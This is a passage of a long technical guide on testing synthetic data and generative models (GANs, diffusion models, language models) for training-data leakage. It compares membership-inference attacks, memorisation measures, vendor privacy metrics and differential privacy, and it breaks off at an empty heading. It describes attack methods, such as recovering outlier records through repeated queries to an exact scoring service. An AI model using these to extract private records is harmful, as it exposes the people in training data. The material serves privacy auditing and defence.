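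Scassola and colleagues, who all work at Aindo, compared ReMIA with other methods on 33 combinations of dataset and generator. They counted a risk as detected if the score was above 50% in every repetition (there were usually four). ReMIA detected a risk in 24 combinations, DOMIAS in 22 and DCR in 3. Even without any leakage, a method whose scores were equally likely to fall above or below 50% would meet this standard in about one in 16 combinations with four repetitions, so a few of the detections could be due to chance.

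Their version of DCR is the share of training records that are closer to the synthetic data than to a held-out set. The other columns in this selection of their results are AUCs, in percent.

| Data and generator | DCR | DOMIAS | ReMIA | Shadow attack on a typical record | Shadow attack on an outlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, BayNet | 76.4 | 78.4 | 79.4 | 82.0 | 82.8 |
| Adult, SynthPop | 56.6 | 59.5 | 67.4 | 66.9 | 79.0 |
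| Adult, CTGAN | 12.5 | 51.0 | 53.3 | 54.2 | 59.2 |
| UK Census, BayNet | 41.6 | 53.5 | 52.7 | 58.0 | 80.0 |
| California housing, BayNet | 74.0 | 73.9 | 80.6 | 53.5 | 81.0 |
| California housing, CTGAN | 9.3 | 50.6 | 51.0 | 51.8 | 86.6 |

Judging by the averages, DCR's three detections were BayNet on Adult and California housing, and SynthPop on Adult. These had the three highest ReMIA scores of all 33 combinations, so DCR identified the most widespread leaks. Its very low values for CTGAN reflect poor fit, because almost every training record was closer to real held-out records than to CTGAN's output.

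BayNet on Adult passed every distance test in Yao and colleagues' experiments but failed this one. The difference doesn't come only from the test. Even a typical record had an AUC of 82% in Scassola and colleagues' version, whereas Yao and colleagues found an AUC below 60% for four-fifths of the records. The two versions must have leaked to very different degrees, perhaps because their settings differed.

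No attack was always the strongest. For BayNet on California housing, ReMIA and DOMIAS clearly indicated a risk, while the shadow attack on a typical record performed close to chance. ReMIA's scores had a rank correlation of 0.64 with attacks on typical records but only 0.17 with attacks on outliers.

That low correlation can matter for one person. For CTGAN on California housing, ReMIA and DOMIAS both scored about 51%, but the attack on the most isolated record reached 86.6%. The attack on the outlier in that dataset reached an AUC of 82.9% even against PrivBayes, a differentially private version of BayNet. PrivBayes used an ε of 10, which formally allows one record to make an outcome up to about 22,000 times as likely.

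## Does the comparison work for image, music and language models?

The comparison works for any model that gives each record a score, if the training and held-out records come from the same population. For images, music and text, testers often take the score from inside the model instead of measuring distances to its output. A gap in such a score shows that part of the model has memorised training records, but the output may not contain copies of them.

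| Kind of model | Score for each record | Sign of memorisation |
|---|---|---|
| GAN | the discriminator's score | higher on training records |
| Diffusion model | error in removing added noise | lower on training records |
| Language model | loss on the text | lower on training records |

### How a GAN's discriminator comes to favour training images

A GAN trains two networks against each other. The generator turns random numbers into images. The discriminator receives a mix of training and generated images and estimates the probability $D(x)$ that each image $x$ is a training image.

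At first, the discriminator can rely on general flaws in the generated images, such as blurred edges. Held-out images don't have these flaws, so they score as highly as training images. The flaws disappear as the generator improves, but the discriminator can still reduce its error by recognising individual training images. The same training images appear in every pass through the data, whereas the generated ones are always new. No update raises the discriminator's score for a particular held-out image, so held-out images end up with lower scores.

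*Preserving Privacy in GANs Against Membership Inference Attack* tracks how a GAN's discriminator scores images during training on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. At first, the discriminator gave high scores to training and held-out digits and very low scores to generated ones. After 100 passes through the data, it scored all three alike. Several hundred passes later, it gave high scores only to the training digits.

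Hayes, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *LOGAN*, used this tendency to make the first membership attacks on generative models. They trained GANs on a random 10% of each of two collections, one of 13,233 photographs of faces and one of 60,000 small pictures of objects (CIFAR-10). An attacker with access to the discriminator scored every image in the collection and flagged the top 10% as training images. An attacker with only generated images trained a new GAN on them, then used its discriminator in the same way. The table shows the share of flags that were correct, which would be about 10% by chance.

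| Images | Type of GAN | Attacker has the discriminator | Attacker has generated images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | DCGAN | 100% | 40% |
| Faces | DCGAN with a variational autoencoder | 100% | 38% |
| Faces | BEGAN | 62% | not tested |
| Objects | DCGAN | 100% | 37% |
| Objects | DCGAN with a variational autoencoder | 80% | 20% |
| Objects | BEGAN | 19% | not tested |

These percentages are easier to compare with other attacks as membership advantages. If training images make up a share $\pi$ of the collection, and the attacker flags exactly that share, a success rate of $s$ gives an advantage of

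$$\frac{s-\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

A success rate of 40% is therefore an advantage of 0.33, and 19% is an advantage of 0.1. The last column shows that the generated images themselves carried information about the training set.

That attack reached 63% when the training set consisted of photographs of the ten people who appeared most often. This is weaker evidence of memorisation than the random split, because the held-out photographs showed other people. The attack would therefore also have worked on a model that had learned only what those ten people generally look like.

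Hayes and colleagues also ranked real images by their average pixel-by-pixel distance from many generated ones, and did no better than guessing. This was a weak test of copying, because one close copy hardly changes an average over many images. The nearest-neighbour rule behind AA would respond to that copy.

An attacker rarely has the discriminator. As Chen, Yu and colleagues (2020) point out in *GAN-Leaks*, which they first released in 2019, developers normally discard it after training. They distinguish four levels of access:

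- the generated images only
- the generated images and the random inputs that produced them
- the generator itself
- the whole model, including the discriminator

Their own attack works at the first three levels. It looks for the closest match to a candidate image that the generator can produce, and treats a close match as evidence of membership. Some images are easy to match whether or not the generator trained on them, so the attacker also trains a reference generator and uses it to adjust each candidate's score. In tests on five GANs and three datasets, this adjustment improved the attack at every level of access.

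### When the discriminator overfits and the generator does not

A GAN's discriminator can memorise training images without the generator copying them. *Preserving Privacy in GANs Against Membership Inference Attack* measures the two separately. For the discriminator, it takes the average score on training images minus the average score on held-out images. For the generator, it uses the ratio

$$m=\frac{\text{average distance from held-out images to the nearest training image}}{\text{average distance from generated images to the nearest training image}}.$$

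A ratio above 1 means the generated images lie closer to the training set than fresh real images do, which suggests memorisation. The researchers trained three GANs on 10% of MNIST, with discriminators of different strengths, and applied the LOGAN attack to the discriminators.

| Discriminator | Gap in average score | Generator's ratio $m$ | Attack success (chance is 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very strong | 0.55 | 1.18 | 60% |
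| Strong | 0.15 | 0.98 | 54% |
| Mild | 0.03 | 0.96 | 32% |

In the middle row, the generated digits were slightly further from the training set than the held-out digits were, yet more than half of the attacker's flags were correct. The attack succeeded because of what the discriminator had memorised. The ratio is an average over 2,000 generated digits and could miss a few copies, so 0.98 doesn't prove that the output was safe. But it shows that a large discriminator gap is not evidence of widespread copying.

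The last row exposes a weakness in the gap itself. The average scores differed by only 0.03, but the attacker still did three times as well as chance. How well an attacker can separate two groups depends on the spread of their scores as well as on their averages. The researchers therefore prefer the Bhattacharyya coefficient $\rho$, which measures how much the two distributions of scores overlap. It is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they don't overlap at all. For two bell curves with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and averages that differ by $\Delta$,

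$$\rho = e^{-\Delta^2/8\sigma^2}.$$

If the difference is 0.03 and $\sigma$ is 0.3, the coefficient is 0.999 and an attacker can hardly tell the groups apart. If $\sigma$ is 0.01, the coefficient falls to 0.32 and the attacker can assign most records to the correct group.

The discriminator gap matters most if the developer releases the discriminator, for example so that others can continue the training. A hospital that publishes only synthetic scans and deletes the discriminator needs to test the scans instead. In Yelmen and colleagues' tests on artificial genomes, the attack was far more accurate when the attacker also had the discriminator.

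### A test on generated music

Neither kind of attack worked on MuseGAN, a model that composes short pieces for five instruments. Chow, Samiullah and colleagues describe the tests in *Assessing the Effectiveness of Membership Inference on Generative Music* (December 2025). They trained one version on half of a collection of 21,425 pieces and another on a tenth of it for ten times as many steps, so that the second would overfit.

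On the first version, 50.4% of the discriminator attack's flags were correct. On the second, the average was 11%, with a peak of 13.4%. The chance levels also differed, because training excerpts made up 49.7% of the candidates in the first test and 10.1% in the second. The membership advantage was therefore about 0.01 in both cases, although Chow and colleagues describe the second result as even worse than the first. With either discriminator, the attack could barely distinguish training excerpts from the other candidates. Another attack, which used distances to the generated music, also failed.

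Chow and colleagues conclude that music is fairly resilient to membership attacks, but they tested only one older model, which is weak evidence for such a broad claim. They also cite a finding that around 10% of certain outputs from another generator, MusicLM, closely resembled its training data.

### The loss gap in diffusion models

A diffusion model generates an image by removing noise step by step, and it has no discriminator. Its developers train a network to recover training images after adding random noise to them. The natural score for an image is the network's *denoising loss*, the average squared difference between the original and the reconstruction.

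Kaiser and Kollmann (2026), in *Beyond Sample Copying*, compare this loss on training and held-out images at each noise level $\sigma$:

$$G(\sigma)=\frac{L_{\text{held-out}}(\sigma)-L_{\text{train}}(\sigma)}{L_{\text{train}}(\sigma)}.$$

The gap is the loss on held-out images minus the loss on training images, so losses of 0.12 and 0.10 give a gap of 0.02. There was a substantial gap in every model tested, across ImageNet and two smaller image collections. It grew with longer training, larger models and smaller datasets, and it was widest at intermediate noise levels.

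The gap arises because a network can minimise its training loss by memorising. Given a noisy image $x$, the reconstruction with the lowest expected error on the training set is a weighted average of the training images $y_1,\ldots,y_n$:

$$y^*(x,\sigma)=\frac{w_1y_1+\cdots+w_ny_n}{w_1+\cdots+w_n},\qquad w_i=e^{-\lVert x-y_i\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}.$$

At low noise, almost all the weight falls on the nearest training image. Suppose each image is a single number and the training images are 0 and 10. Given a noisy value of 1 at a noise level of 1, the formula returns 0. This is correct if the original was the training image 0, but wrong if it was a held-out image of 2. A model that followed the formula exactly could generate only its training images.

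Real networks are less precise. Kaiser and Kollmann represent their imprecision by a number $\delta$ in a simple two-dimensional model, where the reconstruction becomes

$$\frac{\delta^2x+\sigma^2y^*(x,\tilde\sigma)}{\delta^2+\sigma^2},\qquad \tilde\sigma^2=\sigma^2+\delta^2.$$

When the noise level $\sigma$ is much smaller than $\delta$, the network returns the noisy image almost unchanged, so the error is about the same for training and held-out images. When the noise is very strong, the reconstruction $y^*$ is close to the average of the whole training set, and the error is again similar for both groups. Between these extremes, the reconstruction shifts towards nearby training images, which reduces the error only for images the network trained on. A test at a single noise level could therefore miss most of the gap between the two groups.

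Models that generate images of a requested class had a larger gap when the classes were narrower. Each class then contains fewer training images, so the model depends more on each one.

### Pixel distance and learned similarity

The loss gap is weak evidence of whether generated images are copies. To find out, a tester has to compare the generated images with the training images, and pixel distance is a poor measure of their similarity. Shifting a pattern of alternating black and white pixels sideways by one pixel changes every pixel, although the picture looks the same. Scardace, Guarnera and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models*, explain that slight misalignment in medical scans can make pixel comparisons fail in the same way.

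Researchers therefore use *learned similarity*. A separate network, called an encoder, converts each image into a list of numbers, and images with the same content should get similar lists even if one is cropped or darker. Researchers usually compare the lists using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction.

In *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Jing, Hsu and colleagues (2026) use an encoder built to detect copied images. They label a generated image as memorised if its highest similarity to any training image is above 0.9, and as new if it is below 0.5. Their method for spotting copies during generation caught over 99% of the memorised images with about 5% false alarms. But they excluded every image between the two thresholds, so the result applies only to clear cases.

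An encoder built for everyday photographs may represent most brain scans similarly, missing the folds that can identify a patient. Scardace and colleagues trained an encoder, DeepSSIM++, to recognise matching anatomy despite small shifts and changes in brightness. They tested it on brain scans using the F1 score, which balances missed copies against false alarms. On average, it scored 33 percentage points higher than existing methods on aligned scans and 46 points higher on distorted ones.

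A tester still needs held-out scans as a control, because an encoder may represent two healthy brains very similarly. If more generated scans pass the similarity threshold when compared with the training set than with an equal number of held-out scans, only the excess is evidence of copying.

### Bias that held-out loss misses

Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models*, found that diffusion models become biased towards their training images before the held-out loss reaches its minimum. Developers often stop training at that minimum because they assume memorisation begins afterwards. The researchers trained models on separate sets of 1,024 small photographs of faces, then started pairs of models from the same random noise. Two models that have learned only about the population should turn the same noise into nearly the same face.

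The faces became more alike at first, then began to diverge while the held-out loss was still falling. Near the minimum of that loss, some had features that closely resembled those in the nearest training photograph, but were not exact copies. A common test counts a generated image as a copy if its nearest training image is less than a third as far away as the second nearest. It flagged fewer than one image in 1,000 at every stage.

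Divergence alone could have other causes, since no two training runs are identical. Garnier-Brun and colleagues also compared how two networks denoised the same images. Early on, the networks differed by the same amount whether or not one of them had trained on the image. Once the generated faces had begun to diverge, the amount differed between training and held-out images. Comparing training and held-out images therefore revealed a bias that the held-out loss alone did not.

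Their explanation is that a network first learns coarse structure, which is the same in almost any sample of faces. The finer details it learns later depend more on the individual photographs it was trained on. Those details can still improve its reconstructions of unseen faces, so the held-out loss keeps falling while the bias grows. Garnier-Brun and colleagues found the same sequence in artificial data whose true distribution they knew. Their sets of faces were tiny by current standards, so the size of the effect in a large commercial model is unknown.

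Kaiser and Kollmann found a related pattern in models trained on ImageNet. They call it *structural memorisation*, meaning that a model treats training and unseen images differently even if it never outputs a copy. They had the model predict the finished image from partly generated ones, then used a learned similarity measure to compare each prediction with the 20 nearest training images and the 20 nearest held-out images of the same class. The predictions were more similar to the training images, and this bias grew with longer training and larger models. Similarity to the held-out images did not fall, so checking against those alone would not have revealed the change. They leave open whether such a bias leads to copied images or privacy leaks.

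### Loss tests for language models

A language model estimates the probability of each token, a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. Its loss on a text with $T$ tokens is

$$\ell(x)=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(x_t\mid x_1,\ldots,x_{t-1}).$$

The loss is 0.69 if the model gives every token a probability of 0.5, and rises to 2.3 if the probability is 0.1. Training lowers the loss on the training text, so the simplest membership test flags texts with a low loss.

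The difficulty of the text can easily hide this effect. A standard copyright notice has a low loss whether or not that copy was in the training data, and an unusual poem may have a high loss even if the model trained on it. Stronger attacks correct for this by subtracting the loss of a *reference model* that did not train on the text. DOMIAS makes a similar correction for synthetic records.

### Held-out text that anyone can recognise

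Most developers of large language models don't publish a held-out set, so researchers have often made one afterwards from newer documents or another source. An attacker can then tell training texts from held-out texts without using the model. For example, the widely used test set WikiMIA takes its training texts from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its held-out texts from pages about events after January 2023, so a reader could separate many of them by the dates they mention.

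Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tested how well such clues alone identify training items. They built simple classifiers that had no access to any language or image model, yet beat the best published attack on all eight test sets they examined. For five of these sets, the table shows the share of training items identified, at a false-positive rate of 5% for WikiMIA and 1% for the others.

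| Test set | Best published attack | Classifier without the model |
|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Research papers: all earlier months against one later month | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| Research papers: one month against the next | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| LAION-MI (images with captions) | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Project Gutenberg books | 18.8% | 55.1% |

For WikiMIA, the classifier only counted words. The years in their citations were enough to identify older research papers. Classifying every paper that cited nothing from 2022 or later as training data produced no false positives. Even a gap of one month could be detected, because papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain "GPT-4" or a term linked to a conference whose submission deadline fell that month. Das and colleagues had to rebuild the test sets for the research papers and the books from published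 descriptions, so those comparisons are less exact.

LAION-MI was designed to avoid this problem. Its held-out captions were translated into English, and images were selected so that the two groups were hard to tell apart on average. But a few unusual items still distinguished the groups. For example, stray Russian letters were more common in the training captions.

These results show that the published success rates can't establish a leak, because an attack may have detected the age or style of a text instead of whether it was in the training data. Language models may still leak their training data. A useful check is to train a classifier given only the texts to separate training texts from held-out ones. If it does better than chance, the held-out set is a poor control.

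Removing duplicates can also bias a random split. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rare document with two copies. If both copies fall in the training set, a developer who removes duplicates there keeps only one, but if both fall in the held-out set and the developer compares that set only with the training data, both remain. The held-out set then contains more repeats than the training set. Developers can avoid this by removing duplicates from the whole collection before splitting it.

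### Attacks on randomly split text

Wang and colleagues found a way to get a fair split between training and held-out text for models that are already public. Developers shuffle the text before training, so the text a model has processed by any given point comes from the same population as the text it has yet to process. A copy of the model saved at that point has trained only on the first group. For the Pythia models, Wang and colleagues used a copy saved just before the end of the first pass through the data. Classifiers that saw only the text separated the two groups about as well as guessing would, with AUCs between 0.490 and 0.505, so the split passed the check.

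Six published attacks then did no better than guessing. Their AUCs ranged from 0.487 to 0.513 across five models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, and chance alone produces a standard deviation of about 0.013. None of these attacks used separately trained reference models.

Reference models make a clear difference. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models with up to a billion parameters. Each was trained on a random half of a pool of web text, so every text was training data for some models and held out from others. To attack one model, they compared its loss on a text with the losses of 128 reference models, some of which had been trained on that text. The AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699 for models trained on their data once. It rose with repeated passes, in one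 model from 0.573 after the first to 0.797 after the tenth.

The model would not necessarily reproduce a text that this attack identified. Of the 1,000 texts that the attack flagged most strongly in one model, 713 were training texts. The researchers gave the model the first 50 tokens of each and calculated how likely it was to produce the next 50. Even for the most exposed training text, the probability was about one in 100,000. As with GAN discriminators, a score from inside the model could be used to detect memorisation that was hardly visible in the output.

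The most tightly controlled test so far comes from Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of the initial training of OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They kept the text in its original order but replaced 0.135% of it with new documents. These documents came from pairs matched by source, length and difficulty, and a coin toss decided which of each pair went into the training data. The institute's own model, which had seen neither document, served as a comparison.

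The new model made each token of the held-out research papers about 4% more likely than the twin did, because it had trained on many similar papers. Papers it had trained on gained only a further 2%. Without the held-out papers for comparison, familiarity with the subject would have looked like memory of a particular paper.

For documents that the model was trained on once and that did not appear in its earlier training data, the AUC was 0.767 with the twin as the reference. It was 0.745 with a model trained on the original data in a different order, which an attacker could in principle build. It fell to 0.603 with the published model from before this stage of training, and to 0.519 with the loss alone. The loss-only result is close to those in *CheckMIABench*, so the attacks there probably failed more because they were weak than because the models had memorised nothing.

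Even with the twin, the attack found only 3.8% of the training documents at a false-positive rate of 1%, or 8.8% after an adjustment for how much the evidence varied within each document. Short, formulaic posts from a question-and-answer site were much easier to identify. With a threshold set for that site alone, the attack found 52% of them.

Individual documents were easier to detect if the model had seen them repeatedly. The attack found 6% of research papers that the model had seen once, 41% of those it had seen four times and 79% of those it had seen eight times, although the figures for repeated papers are each based on only about 100 pairs. The AUC also rose, to 0.99, when Banaei and colleagues compared the average score of 20 training documents with that of 20 held-out ones. A publisher with many articles and a good set of held-out texts could therefore show that a model had trained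 on its collection, even if it couldn't prove this for any single article.

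## What can a data holder claim after measuring the gap?

A hospital that finds a gap near zero can claim that its test found no sign of widespread copying, and it can estimate how much copying the test would have missed. It can't claim that the synthetic data is anonymous, though some makers of evaluation tools treat a good score as proof of privacy.

### What tool makers say a pass means

SynthEval, an open-source library for evaluating synthetic tables, calculates the AA gap under the name "privacy loss". Its developers present the gap as a privacy metric that is also useful for checking overfitting, although it detects overfitting more directly. *SynthEval* (Lautrup, Hyrup and colleagues, 2024) lists 0 as the best value and sets no pass mark.

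Other tools report the share of synthetic records that lie closer to the training set than to the held-out set. SDV, another open-source library, has a test called *DCROverfittingProtection*, whose score is twice the share of synthetic rows that are not closer to the training set, capped at 1. A file therefore scores 1 whenever no more than half of its rows are closer to the training set, although SDV's developers describe a score of 1 as meaning that the synthetic data is never closer to the training data. They also say that data from a generator that generalises well is "not leaking any values", but the test cannot establish this.

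SDV's formula also counts ties in the hospital's favour. If 40% of the synthetic rows exactly match records in both real sets, the score stays at 1 until more than 83% of the other rows lie closer to the training set. *Benchmarking Synthetic Tabular Data* (Sidorenko, Platzer and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by splitting ties evenly.

Clearbox AI makes the strongest claim in its *Privacy evaluation*. It says that if the share of synthetic records closer to the training set than to the held-out set is near or below 50%, it would "not be possible to infer" whether a particular person was in the training data. But Yao and colleagues inferred this for some people from data that had passed similar tests. Clearbox AI also treats a share above 50% as a sign that many records are easy to re-identify, though a perfect generator would exceed 50% about half the time by chance.

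MOSTLY AI's *Evaluate generator quality* describes a commercial tool that sets aside 10% of the records. It converts each record into text and then, with a small language model, into a list of 384 numbers. The tool reports two averages, the distance from each synthetic record to its nearest training record and to its nearest held-out record. In the company's example these are 0.075 and 0.077. MOSTLY AI says the two should be equal but sets no limit on the difference. It also says that its models "never memorize data points", but an average distance cannot prove that. NVIDIA combines a membership test with two other metrics into a privacy score out of ten.

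*XGenBoost* (2026), which presents a generator for tabular data, uses SDV's test as a general check for overfitting. It calls the measure "merely a proxy" for privacy and warns against ranking two generators if both have shares of 50% or less.

### The case against pass/fail tests

Ganev and De Cristofaro (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics*, examined the public claims of 12 synthetic-data companies. Almost all said that their products complied with privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR, although five offered no differentially private training. (Ganev worked for one of the 12, Hazy, at the time.)

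They studied the same three distance tests as Yao and colleagues, along with two filters that delete risky synthetic records. They did not study the AA gap, and some of their objections apply to it more than others.

The first objection is that the tests have no stated threat model. Nobody specifies what the attacker knows, what they want to find out or how many synthetic datasets they can obtain. Even if 100 synthetic datasets each pass, a hospital still doesn't know what someone could learn from all of them together. The gap has a slight advantage here because its real-side half corresponds to a particular membership test, though an attacker would probably choose a stronger one.

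The tests also treat privacy as a property of one dataset instead of the process that made it. Ganev and De Cristofaro drew 1,000 synthetic datasets directly from the true distribution, as a perfect generator would, and only 274 passed all three tests. When they kept one synthetic dataset and split the real records at random 1,000 times, it passed 380 times. No generator had seen the training records, so none of these failures was a leak. They occurred because the tests require synthetic records to be at least as far from the training data as held-out records are, and chance often decides which group is closer.

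A rule that the gap must not exceed zero would also fail a perfect generator about half the time. A permutation test solves that problem, but a gap measured on one synthetic set still describes only that set. Yale and colleagues define the gap as an average over many synthetic sets, so in principle it describes the generator, though only as trained in a single run.

Their third objection applies fully to the gap. A held-out comparison contrasts one group of people with another, so it doesn't show how the output would change if the hospital removed one patient's record, which is what matters to that patient. Yao and colleagues could trace the leak from the one Dutch-born person in their data only because they trained generators with and without that person's record.

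Averages can also hide copied records, as Ganev and De Cristofaro show with an artificial file. It contained a very slightly altered copy of every outlier in the training data, plus a single central point repeated five times for each training record. The file passed all three tests, and the gap would probably not reveal the copies either. A sample of 1,000 synthetic records would include only about a fifth of the copied outliers, producing a gap of roughly 0.01, less than one standard deviation. However, Train AA and Test AA would both be above 0.9, so the hospital would at least see that the file was useless.

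### What the scores themselves can reveal

Some companies let customers generate as many synthetic datasets as they like, edit them and score each one against the training data. Ganev and De Cristofaro found that this service can leak more than the synthetic data does. An exact score depends on the real training records, so a customer can learn about a person by adding that person's record to a file and checking whether the score changes. Two scores were enough to identify a training record with certainty for all five generators. Three established attacks that did not use the scores had AUCs between 0.51 and 0.95 against the same generators.

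Ganev and De Cristofaro also requested many scores and used them to recover complete records that they had not known. Across their datasets and generators, they recovered between 78% and 100% of the outliers in the training data.

The attack still recovered more than 95% of the outliers in a simple six-column dataset when the generators were trained with differential privacy at an ε of 0.1 or 1. The noise protected the generator, but the scoring tool computed exact scores from the raw records. The attack also recovered about 79% of the training records when the generator merely picked a value for each column at random. Such a generator has almost nothing to leak, so the information must have come from the scores.

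A differential privacy guarantee covers only the calculations that include the required noise. The company could add noise to the scores too, but each new score would use up more of the privacy budget, and eventually the company would have to stop generating data. Similarly, a hospital that trains its generator with differential privacy uses the raw records outside the guarantee if it then publishes an exact gap or keeps producing files until one passes.

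The danger is much smaller when a hospital publishes one file and one score. In that situation, Ganev and De Cristofaro recovered only 8% to 17% of the outliers in the six-column dataset, and at most 32% of their guesses were right. They recovered none from the more complex datasets.

They did not attack the gap. But it is also an exact calculation on the training records, so it could leak information in the same way if outsiders could score their own files. With 1,000 records in each set, changing one label moves AA by 0.0005. Rounding to two decimal places would therefore hide most changes caused by one person, though it offers no formal guarantee. The hospital should publish a single rounded figure and not run a scoring service.

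If a generator fails the test, the data holder should not respond by deleting the synthetic records that are too close to real ones. Retraining the generator to overfit less is safer, because the deletions leave empty spaces that can reveal training records. In data with two columns, these spaces revealed every training outlier. With a limit of 12 hours, the attack's success rate fell to 84% with three columns and 1% with four. But if a tool lets users generate records with chosen values, an attacker can search for the empty space around one known person even in a table with more than 100 columns.

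Before publishing, Ganev and De Cristofaro gave two leading companies 90 days to respond. One stopped offering filters alongside differentially private training. The other added support for differentially private training and changed its marketing, but kept its similarity tests.

### Why the gap is still worth measuring

Measuring the gap takes little computation. The hospital needs only its synthetic file, the original split and a nearest-neighbour search, and it doesn't have to retrain any models. Attacks that train many generators, by contrast, took Ganev and De Cristofaro up to 124 hours for a single target.

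Measuring the gap also catches gross failures, including some unrelated to the generator's design. If a script mistakenly exported the training table as the synthetic data, the gap would be close to 0.5, which would expose the error even if nobody suspected it. If the script exported the held-out table instead, the gap would be close to −0.5. That mistake would pass all three tests that Ganev and De Cristofaro studied and receive a perfect score from SDV. A hospital should therefore investigate a large gap in either direction.

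Ganev and De Cristofaro themselves defend empirical tests as a way of finding bugs. In the June 2024 talk *Empirical privacy metrics*, Desfontaines is also willing to use better versions of them as warning signs. Passing such a test, however, doesn't mean that the data is safe.

### What officials and experts recommend

*Privacy-preserving Data Synthesis*, from Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, recommends testing in two stages. The data holder first runs quick "smoke tests" for close matches, duplicates and copied outliers. It then simulates attacks that try to determine whether a record was in the training data, infer a sensitive attribute or reconstruct a record. Both stages use held-out records as a control.

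The AA gap belongs in the first stage. In the second, the hospital has to decide who might attack the data and what they would know. GovTech Singapore treats attacks as a greater concern for a public release than for data that stays inside an organisation. It also warns that a successful attack may rely on knowledge or computing power that no real attacker would have. Its guidance is too strict in calling every exact match a clear privacy violation, because some matches arise by chance.

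Pilgram and colleagues asked a panel of privacy experts to rate statements over three rounds. The panel agreed that data holders should not use stand-alone similarity metrics to report privacy. A gap reported without a membership or attribute attack is such a metric, even though it has a held-out baseline. However, the panel supported the idea behind that baseline and recommended comparing how well attribute attacks work on members and non-members.

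Some of its other recommendations affect how a hospital should test:

- Base the test on the fields an attacker is likely to know. Assuming that the attacker knows every field may look cautious, but in the panel's background analysis, membership attacks on average found less risk when they used more fields. The AA gap normally uses them all.
- Calculate the risk for every record before concentrating on the ones that seem vulnerable, because unusual records are not always the most exposed.
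- When assessing a generator, report the results for several synthetic datasets as well as for the one intended for release.

The panel did not agree on a threshold. One statement proposed a limit of 0.2 for a particular membership score, but the experts remained uncertain about it. A hospital that uses a threshold for the gap therefore has to justify it.

Haney, Pujol and Desfontaines, in *The search for better empirical privacy metrics*, set out six criteria for a good metric. The gap meets some of them:

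| Criterion | Does the AA gap meet it? |
|---|---|
| The score measures the success of a clearly defined attack | Partly: the real-side half does, but the overall average does not |
| The score is hard to game and covers many kinds of attack | No: it uses one fixed rule |
| It can measure the risk to subgroups and outliers | Partly: it works for large subgroups but not for individuals |
| Users can measure the uncertainty and reduce it | Yes, with a permutation test and more records |
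| Users can compare it with a formal limit on risk | No: the gap does not convert directly into a value of ε |
| It runs in a reasonable time | Yes |

Haney and colleagues prefer *privacy auditing*. The auditor decides at random whether to include a chosen record in the training data, generates synthetic data and lets a simulated attacker guess whether the record was included. Repeating this many times gives a reliable estimate of the attacker's success rate but requires training a new generator each time. A newer method tests many records in one training run by including a random selection of them. It takes much less computing, but it can't detect every attack that the slower method can.

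A hospital that has already trained its generator can run the attack on its existing training and held-out records instead. This needs no retraining, but the hospital can no longer add records designed to expose a leak. Haney and colleagues found few attacks that worked in this setting, and those mostly exploited peculiarities of the generator. Under their own framework, they also report successful attacks on every combination of dataset and generator they tried, often where open-source metrics had indicated safety. They give no figures, so it is hard to judge how serious those leaks were.

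Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026), in *Position*, argue that anyone who claims synthetic data is private has to support that claim, because being synthetic does not make data private. They reviewed papers from three major AI conferences in 2024 and 2025 and found that many used synthetic data and invoked privacy without testing it. Legal standards also differ. European regulators want a case-by-case assessment, while some laws treat synthetic data as non-personal if it has no direct identifiers. Zhao and colleagues cite Utah legislation as an example of such laws.

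One proposed standard lets people use synthetic data to reduce exposure without further justification. Anyone who presents the data as evidence of privacy must state the threat, say which risks the claim covers and which it leaves open, and provide at least one kind of evidence, such as a differential privacy guarantee, an attack or a breakdown of risk by group. The standard is easy to apply, but a weak attack could satisfy it, so readers also need to know what the attack could detect.

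### What differential privacy adds

Differential privacy limits the success of every possible membership attack, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. Nnona (2026), in *CoRTeC*, states the limit for the case where δ is 0:

$$\text{true-positive rate}-\text{false-positive rate}\le\frac{e^{\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}.$$

The limit follows from two requirements. An attack can flag a member at most $e^\varepsilon$ times as often as it would if that person's record were absent, and it can clear a non-member at most $e^\varepsilon$ times as often as it would if their record were present. At ε = 2, an attack that flags members 88% of the time must flag non-members at least 12% of the time, so its advantage cannot exceed about 0.76. The limit is 0.05 at ε = 0.1 and 0.9999 at ε = 10. This limit is tighter than the one Yeom and colleagues proved.

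Training a model with differential privacy limits how much any one patient's record can influence the synthetic data, which no measured gap can guarantee. The limit applies to outliers as well as typical patients, whatever the attacker already knows, and it still holds if someone later copies, edits or combines the synthetic records. Because it comes from the training procedure, a hospital doesn't need to guess which attack to test.

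The hospital still has to check what the guarantee protects. Nnona's applies to one row. If a patient has five admissions in five rows, an ε of 2 per row becomes 10 for the patient, and the limit is then almost meaningless. If δ is above 0, the guarantee also allows a small probability of failure, and Zhao and colleagues warn that this failure can affect people with rare records. Stronger protection usually makes the data less accurate, and Ganev and De Cristofaro note that outliers and under-represented groups often lose the most accuracy.

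According to Desfontaines, a successful attack gives a lower bound on the risk, and differential privacy gives an upper bound. When the upper bound is very loose, an attack gives a better idea of what an attacker can achieve in practice.

Measurements can also expose errors in the privacy software. At ε = 0.5, no attack should have an advantage above 0.245. If an attack reaches 0.4 on thousands of records, the generator doesn't provide the protection that its developer claims. A wide gap can't prove this by itself, but it is a quick way to find out that something is wrong. Nnona's software therefore includes a membership attack, a distance test and a memorisation test, even though the method has a formal guarantee.

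### Two statements for a data release

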